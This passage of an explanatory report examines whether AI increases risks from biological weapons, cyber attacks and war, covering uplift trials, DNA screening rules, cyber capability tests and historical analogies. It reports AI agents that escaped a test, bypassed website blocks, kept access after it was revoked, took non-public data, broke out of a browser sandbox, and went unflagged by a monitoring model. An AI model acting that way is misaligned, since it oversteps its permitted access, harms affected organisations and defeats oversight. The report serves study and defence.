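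Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 participants to two groups. The 76 in one group could use the internet but no AI, and the 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. All participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, but nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group each participant was in.

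The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The AI group did somewhat better on narrower measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. AI seems to have helped people start and make more progress, though it did not help more of them finish.

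#### Why the result is inconclusive

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so two or three more successes in one group would have changed the result. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. The actual rates were much lower, which left them only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

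The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5 per cent. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold effect on a typical task, at least for novices using those AI models, but it cannot settle whether there was a smaller effect.

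A smaller effect could still matter if it applied at every stage. If the gain of 1.42 multiplied across the three core tasks, people with AI would be 2.9 times as likely to complete them all. But the same statistical model estimated a gain of only 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the data show no sign of such compounding.

The trial was easier than real life in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home or ask anybody for help, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could keep trying for longer.

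#### Wrong answers and missing skills

The usual explanation for such results is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing. The trial provides some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because a video can show how to do something with your hands. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

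But Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, because the models frequently gave incorrect advice (summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*).

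The models in the trial are now well over a year old. A better chatbot would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would not improve anyone's manual skill. Novices using today's models might do considerably better if bad advice was the main obstacle, or about as badly as before if the obstacle was practical skill.

### Tests on a screen

AI's results look much more impressive on tests that involve no lab work. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while novices with AI scored 28 per cent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own.

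In February 2026, Calvin Zhang and colleagues, including researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio, published a wider experiment in which novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

The significance of a 4.16-fold improvement depends on the starting point. A novice who went from 5 to 21 per cent of answers correct would have improved by about that much and would still get most of them wrong. Novices may also fail to get correct answers from the models, or to recognise them. That could explain why people with AI scored so far below AI alone on the virology test, though the highest AI-alone scores come from newer models than the novices used.

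*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials that used human participants. In 2024, RAND and Anthropic each found no significant benefit from the models of the time. A 2025 trial of Anthropic's Claude models found uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial that year with only eight people and found no evidence of uplift. The larger figures rise over time, but the trials measured different things, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a single trend.

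Trials with 2026 models have begun, but they don't yet show how far AI helps with a biological attack. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote a plan for making a biological weapon. Some had help from Beam, a new model, and others from Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Assessors checked the plans for 14 features that a workable plan would need, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. The trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result. It also compared two AI models, so it could show whether Beam added to the existing danger but not how large that danger was. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

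### How developers rate their own models

In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability. A model with that rating could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and applied the rating as a precaution. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and Google also tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out such help.

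Anthropic went further in June 2026, writing in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged, however, that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model could save a capable team months of work on a known weapon without being able to help the team invent a new one.

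The companies make these judgements themselves. Each company sets its own thresholds, chooses which tests count and decides whether a model has passed. It cannot publish every detail without informing attackers. A company may want to play down a danger so that it can release a model, or emphasise one to show how powerful its model is.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body outside the companies, has checked some of the underlying abilities. In December 2025 it reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This supports the companies' caution, but having a written protocol is still far from having a working weapon.

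The research is also not fully independent. Two funders of the trial by Hong and colleagues each had a representative on its advisory board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. But the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

### What each safeguard can stop

RAND warns that no single safeguard will be enough, and in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) the biologist Steph Guerra sets out a layered strategy. An attack has several stages, so a safeguard that fails at one may matter less if another works later. The main ones compare as follows:

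| Safeguard | Stage it blocks | Legal status in late 2026 | What open-weight models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Learning and planning | Mostly left to companies | Users can remove them |
| Vetted access | Expert-level help for strangers | Voluntary | Anyone can download the model |
| Screening of DNA orders | Getting the material | US rules for federally funded buyers, in full force from October 2027; guidance in Britain | Little, if screeners keep up with new designs |
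| Detection, treatment and vaccines | Spread after a release | Depends mainly on public funding | Little, and defenders can use the models too |

### Refusals, classifiers and vetted access

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers that check the conversation separately. Researchers can measure part of this with benchmarks such as *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse risky requests in biology. But a refusal prevents harm only if the person asking cannot get the same help elsewhere.

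Expert tests give good reason to doubt that the refusals are reliable. In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the *New York Times* that several widely available ones had given them detailed help with imagined attacks. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The company added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Another expert compared current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence".

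Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers contained public information and would not enable anyone to do real harm. Both sides could be right, since an answer may alarm an expert without giving a novice enough help to cause harm. The experts also knew what to ask and could tell when an answer was good.

California and the European Union require developers of the most powerful models to address catastrophic risks, but they leave most of the details to the companies and neither prescribes a particular filter.

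Company safeguards do not work well once a company publishes a model's weights. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot watch for misuse or close an account. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind, which suggests that safeguards may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months rather than years.

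Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3 shows a further difficulty, which is that small increases in help to attackers can compound across releases. It is reasonable to measure how much a new model adds to what people can already download, but if each of ten releases were 10 per cent more helpful to an attacker than the last, each would look like a small step, and the tenth would be about 2.6 times as helpful as the starting model.

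Another gap is that rules that apply only to the largest models would not cover specialised biology models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that these can be much smaller than general chatbots and still design new viruses that infect bacteria.

Under vetted access, a company checks who its users are and gives full help with biology only to those with a legitimate reason, rather than refusing everyone. This would protect medical research, which some scientists fear tighter restrictions would damage. In late 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to its Gemini models. The lab will support work on medicines and vaccines and try to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

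Vetting keeps out strangers but not trusted insiders. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed any vetting.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely buy DNA made to order. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. The great advantage of screening is that it applies no matter which AI model the customer used, if any.

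In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests. They did not show that the proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. The Hindustan Times concludes that screening needs constant maintenance, which requires funding.

#### The new American rules

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that replaces a weaker framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which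 make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. These machines will have to block any job that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards and check that screeners meet them, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

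The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's role depends on funding.

Congress could close the gap. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require gene suppliers to screen their orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

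Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, along with leaders of the American companies that make the DNA. The letter warns of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode", a passage Senator Jon Ossoff quoted to the White House (Ossoff (2026)). AI companies have an interest in screening because it puts the burden on another industry, but the DNA makers who signed would bear that burden themselves.

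#### Other countries

DNA is easy to ship, so a country's own rules protect it only partly. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that no binding global standard requires every supplier to screen orders. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

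Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 that covers all suppliers and users, including those that receive no public money, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The guidance is broader than the American policy but carries no comparable penalties. The European Union has no mandatory screening system for all its members. One aim of its proposed Biotech Act is to prevent the misuse of biotechnology, according to *Closing the implementation gap*, but politicians were still debating it in October 2026 (OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026)).

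American screening rules may have some effect abroad even without a treaty. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that foreign suppliers may start screening so they can sell to American customers. That incentive would be stronger if the rules covered the whole American market.

#### How much coverage would be enough

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want screening to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers.

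If exactly 80 per cent of suppliers screened orders and 90 per cent of those would catch a particular dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would be stopped 72 per cent of the time. The protection would be much weaker if attackers knew which suppliers might let the order through, so Monrad and colleagues also want public information to leave attackers uncertain about this. A screening law that covered every supplier would reduce the need for secrecy.

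### Detection, treatment and vaccines

If an attacker gets past the other safeguards, the remaining defence is to limit how far the disease spreads and how many people it kills. Early detection is very valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every week, an outbreak found four weeks sooner is one-sixteenth the size.

Defenders can also prepare treatments in advance. After the anthrax letters of 2001, about 32,000 Americans took preventive antibiotics, and only 22 people became infected. But anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and the drugs already existed. For a new contagious disease, there may be no drug or vaccine ready. In 2020, the first COVID-19 vaccine to be authorised after large trials came about 11 months after the virus was sequenced. That was extraordinarily fast by earlier standards but much too slow to prevent a pandemic, and about 1.5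 million people had died by then.

AI may help defenders as much as it helps attackers. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural pathogens and ones engineered with AI, and faster drug discovery is one of AI developers' main hopes. But defenders, unlike attackers, have to prove that what they make is safe. A vaccine must go through trials, manufacturing and delivery to patients, and better software would speed up these steps less than it would speed up design.

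These defences work whether a disease comes from an attack, a laboratory accident or nature, so they would be worth having even if AI added little to the danger. Their weakness is that governments tend to lose interest between epidemics. SFist reports that the Trump administration has cut some biodefence funding and left important posts unfilled.

Identifying who carried out a biological attack is harder than treating its victims. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert group, says the United States is still not fully ready to identify the attacker. Better attribution would help deter attacks and make retaliation against the wrong country less likely.

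## Whether AI cyber attacks could cause mass harm or start a war

A cyber attack needs no dangerous material, and one program can reach thousands of organisations in an afternoon. People who fear that AI will let small groups cause mass harm therefore often mention hacking alongside disease. Governments also hack one another constantly, and an attack that killed nobody might still start a war. Whether states would fight over cyber attacks is a separate question from how deadly AI could make them, and the evidence for each is different.

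### How far AI can carry out an attack

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made up some login details and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. They stole data but did no physical damage.

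Later models have done more in controlled tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts.

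In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing the whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally difficult, a model that succeeded at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time would complete the attack in 30 per cent of attempts. At about 98.4 per cent per step, it would complete the attack in 60 per cent of attempts.

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and even a small chance of being stopped at each step compounds over a long attack. If defenders had an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping the attack at each step, a success rate of 60 per cent would fall to about 12 per cent. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

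In September 2026 OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-6 Astra, its highest rating for cyber capability, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model earns that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In one test, Astra broke out of the protected area in which a browser runs web pages and took actions on the computer itself. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, based on what Astra can do with tools and access that most users do not get.

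AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. The next two leading models exceeded both trends, but AISI does not know whether progress has permanently sped up. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so the test is almost too easy for the best models.

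### From a breached network to deaths

An attacker who controls an office network can steal files or lock the computers, but to kill people they usually have to disrupt something physical, get past the equipment that prevents accidents, and keep the system broken for longer than people can cope without it. Past attacks on power grids mostly failed to keep the power off that long. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand. A second attack, near Kyiv in 2016, caused a blackout of about an hour. Neither attack caused any reported deaths.

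A longer blackout can kill. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, many of them for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. An attacker who caused a similar blackout in freezing weather might kill hundreds of people. Hendrycks and colleagues are particularly worried about damage to large transformers, which can take years to replace, and about tampering that lets contaminated water into the public supply. No known cyber attack has caused either on a large scale.

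The cyber attack that most resembled an attempt to cause a deadly industrial accident happened in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Malware called Triton reached the safety system designed to shut down a petrochemical plant before a fire or toxic leak. A mistake in the malware apparently triggered a shutdown, which exposed the intrusion. The United States later blamed a Russian government institute. The attack shows that someone was prepared to interfere with equipment that protects lives, but also that it is hard to predict how a particular plant will react. AI could help an attacker understand the equipment, but it would still need accurate information about the plant.

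In August 2026 the NSA (2026), the US electronic intelligence agency, warned that attackers were using AI-written programs to target Siemens controllers, small computers that run machinery in American factories, power systems and waterworks. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

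Attacks on hospitals have the clearest link to deaths. In 2024, criminals disabled a company that tested blood for London hospitals, and King's College Hospital later found that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals. About 3 in 100 of the mostly elderly patients they studied normally died in hospital, compared with about 4 in 100 of those already there when an attack began. They estimate that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 of these patients from 2016 to 2021.

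If AI let someone disable 1,000 hospitals at once, each with 100 patients, one extra death per 100 patients would mean about 1,000 deaths. The number could be higher, because ambulances would have no working hospital nearby, but it would still be far below the toll of a severe epidemic. A national blackout lasting months would be much worse, since water, food and medicine all depend on electricity, but nobody has shown that hackers could keep the power off for that long. The record therefore gives more reason to fear hundreds or thousands of deaths than millions.

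### How states have responded to cyber attacks

States have generally not treated cyber attacks, even destructive ones, as a reason for war. Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. Iran did not respond with military force, although bombing the same machines would have been an obvious act of war. Hackers linked to Iran later disrupted the websites of American banks and wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but it is uncertain whether these attacks were revenge for Stuxnet.

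Stuxnet may have delayed a war by giving Israel an alternative to air strikes. If so, the delay ended in 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Natanz.

NotPetya did much more economic damage, about $10 billion in total by the White House's estimate. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia eight months later, and the United States then imposed sanctions and brought criminal charges. Russia denied responsibility. Several of the worst-hit companies were based in NATO countries, but no government responded with force.

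Albania, another NATO member, also held back after Iranian hackers disrupted its government services in 2022. It considered invoking the alliance's mutual defence clause but in the end only broke off diplomatic relations with Iran.

Studies of many incidents reach similar conclusions. In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had hacked each other, and that most attacks were limited. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared cyber attacks with fighting in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016 and found that the hacking had no discernible effect on the fighting. Both studies could include only publicly known attacks, and governments keep many others secret.

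Experiments help show whether the restraint comes from the small amount of damage or from something about cyber attacks themselves. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans and found them less willing to use force after a cyber attack than after a bombing with similar effects. Schneider also reviewed US Naval War College war games from 2011 to 2016 and found that the participating officials and officers were reluctant to answer cyber attacks with force. In later games with 580 players, which Schneider ran with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, fear of cyber threats to nuclear command did not lead players to rush to use nuclear weapons.

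Secrecy probably explains some of this restraint. A leader can ignore an attack that the public has not noticed, or respond with another hack that the enemy can ignore. A hack can also replace a more violent response. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

### Why restraint might not last

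The record of restraint comes almost entirely from attacks that killed nobody, and lethal attacks might provoke a different response. Ryan Shandler and colleagues tested this in *Cyberterrorism and public support for retaliation* (2022) by showing invented television reports of attacks on infrastructure to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only cyber attacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained the effect better than fear did. AI could therefore remove one of the main reasons for restraint if it helped hackers turn a network breach into a deadly accident.

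An increase in the number of attacks could also make war more likely, even if each attack remained unlikely to cause one. Suppose there had been 400 known incidents between rivals in 20 years and none had led to war. The chance of war from each could still be as high as 0.75 per cent, since a risk of that size would leave about a 5 per cent chance of all 400 passing peacefully. If AI raised the number of incidents from 20 to 200 a year, the same risk would mean an average of 1.5 wars a year. The real risk is probably much smaller, because most incidents are minor, but a peaceful record at 20 incidents a year is limited evidence of what would happen at 200.

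A government may also be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that an intruder who breaks in to gather information could often use the same access to cause damage. In 2024 the United States said that Chinese hackers had been inside some of its infrastructure for at least five years, and concluded that they were preparing to disrupt it in a future conflict. American officials had time to investigate because the two countries were at peace. If AI carried out many such intrusions within hours during a crisis over Taiwan, officials might have to assume that an attack had begun.

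The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI would shorten the time for decisions. According to Anthropic, Claude made thousands of requests at the peak of the 2025 espionage campaign, often several per second. But a fast attack does not always require a fast response. A country whose banks are offline can usually wait a week before deciding whom to punish. A country is under much more pressure to respond quickly if the attack has disabled its air defences and it expects bombs to follow.

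Cyber attacks can make war more likely by helping an invader, even if they do not provoke retaliation. On the morning of Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukrainian forces relied on. If AI could reliably cripple an opponent's defences, leaders might start a war they would otherwise expect to lose. The restraint experiments do not test this danger, because they measure how people respond to a hack, not whether a successful hack would tempt the attacker to invade.

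Governments that have responded to hacking with force have usually been at war already. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, when the two sides were already exchanging fire. This suggests AI-driven attacks are more likely to widen an existing conflict than to start one.

### Intrusions that no government ordered

In 2026 AI companies discovered that their agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' systems. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) revealed that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site to use as a message board. Later that month ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026)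 reported unexpected activity on American government sites. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about such incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, told the Science Media Centre that he would be careful about saying the agent that hacked Hugging Face had "gone rogue", because the phrase suggests it had developed a motive of its own. The Australian case supports his caution, because OpenAI had given an agent an ordinary research question about medical spending and the agent broke into a government website while looking for the answer.

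An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website that provided statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. When the site blocked its access to certain information, the agent bypassed the controls and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says it may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

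The disclosure was very slow. Documents released to the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes, show how long each stage took:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a mailbox for tips from the public | 83 |
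| 11 September | Government cybersecurity staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government told the public | 97 |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that waiting had been a mistake. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email.

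Australia is an American ally, and it treated the intrusion as a possible crime by a company. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a taskforce would consider whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether the law was adequate. A rival government might respond differently. Suppose an American company's AI agent had entered a Chinese defence ministry system during a confrontation over Taiwan. Chinese investigators might trace it to a company that also supplied the Pentagon, and Washington's denial of involvement would be hard to believe even if true.

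Under international law, a state is not normally responsible for a private company's actions unless it directed or controlled them. That rule would not help much if Beijing suspected that Washington had given the order. The company might also be unable to explain what had happened until long after the crisis was over. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia, whereas the Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. Governments could pass on an explanation through a channel such as the one for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, but only after the company had provided it.

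An accidental intrusion would probably not start a war by itself, since states have tolerated much more damaging deliberate hacks by their rivals. It could still make an existing crisis worse. As accidents became more common, governments would also find it easier to pass off deliberate attacks as accidents.

The agents have sometimes gone further than they did in Australia. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported two more cases in October that OpenAI rated as critical. In one, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, an agent sent to look for public information changed an organisation's internal system, kept its access after the changes were reversed, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. In the other, an agent got around a block on a government website and took 24 years of hospital bed data. Neither agent was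 trying to cause damage, but even without that intent, an unplanned change to a power plant's control system could be dangerous.

### Limiting access and fixing flaws

Companies have responded to these abilities partly by restricting who can use them. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that Anthropic considered Mythos too powerful for general release. OpenAI released Astra more widely but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give other defenders access later.

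Ordinary users get a version of Astra that should refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI also monitors accounts and uses separate filters, which should make repeated attempts harder. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work.

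Restricting access mainly buys time for defenders to find flaws before attackers have an equally good model. The time may be short, since the best open-weight models may be only months behind. It also helps only if people install the repairs. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. (It could reach some updated computers too, because it also stole passwords.)

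Software such as web browsers gets frequent updates, but some infrastructure goes years or even decades without them. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that operators may be unable to stop a system to update it, other equipment may work only with the old software, or the developer may have gone out of business. Suppose that defenders get a new model six months before attackers do and publish a repair after one month. A browser that updates within a week is repaired well before attackers get the model, but a water company that takes 18 months to install the repair remains exposed for more than a year after that.

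Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. However, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, and built a newer test. As AI gets better at exploiting known flaws, organisations that are slow to update will be in more danger, even if AI also finds more flaws for defenders to fix.

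Operators can protect old equipment in other ways. The NSA advises them to disconnect industrial controllers from the internet wherever possible, control who can use them and watch for unusual activity. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls on large technology companies, ideally with government encouragement, to help secure small businesses, free software and old industrial systems, whose owners often cannot afford the work. Utilities can also keep the equipment and staff needed to run their systems by hand, which is how Ukrainian engineers ended the 2015 blackout quickly.

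Limits on customers do not prevent accidents with a company's own agents, which often happen inside the company before a model's release. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into forbidden systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it covers only one kind of test. OpenAI also relies on monitoring, which can fail. In the hospital-bed case, the AI model that checked the agent's work did not consistently flag the agent's actions.

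Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and Information Age says OpenAI would welcome one. A reporting deadline would have shortened the month OpenAI took to email the government after recording the Medicare intrusion, but not the nearly eight weeks before that, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done.

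## What earlier technologies did to war and mass killing

No state has transformative AI yet, so people debating its dangers often compare it with railways, atomic bombs, radio and other technologies that changed war or persecution. Each can test a particular claim about AI, but none resembles AI in every way that matters.

### Railways and the hope of a quick victory in 1914

Some people fear that AI will persuade leaders they can win quickly if they attack first. Railways encouraged a similar belief in Europe. In 1870 Prussia and its allies used them to move about 460,000 soldiers to the French border in under three weeks, and they captured the French emperor within seven weeks of the declaration of war. By 1914 Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, then send its army east by train before Russia was ready. When Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, German generals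 thought every day of delay would hurt their chances.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) that Europe's leaders had greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking. Machine guns and artillery favoured defenders, and about 300,000 French soldiers were dead by the end of 1914. In his view, the false belief made leaders more willing to strike first and more afraid of shifts in power. Russia was building railways that would let it mobilise much faster by 1917, and in the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, reportedly urged a preventive war while Germany could still win.

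A. J. P. Taylor suggested that railway timetables took the decision for war in 1914 out of statesmen's hands, but Marc Trachtenberg replied in 1990 that the statesmen knew mobilisation meant war and went ahead anyway. Keir Lieber argued in 2007 that German planners did not really expect a short war, and Moltke had warned the Kaiser in 1905 that the next war would exhaust even the winner. If Lieber is right, the hope of a quick victory cannot explain the war by itself. Germany's fear of a stronger Russia, an example of the commitment problem, holds up better against these objections.

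The comparison between the railways of 1914 and AI fails in two ways. Railway lines are hard to hide, so general staffs could estimate how fast a rival would mobilise, but nobody can count AI capabilities in that way. Nuclear weapons can also now destroy all of a country's cities in an afternoon, a threat no government faced in 1914.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Rendall and colleagues write that states have historically started preventive wars when they feared a rival could gain a decisive advantage. The United States did not start one between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and knew the Soviet Union was trying to build them.

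General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that other Americans were still calling for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. President Truman's government rejected the idea, and in 1950 the Air Force suspended a general who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

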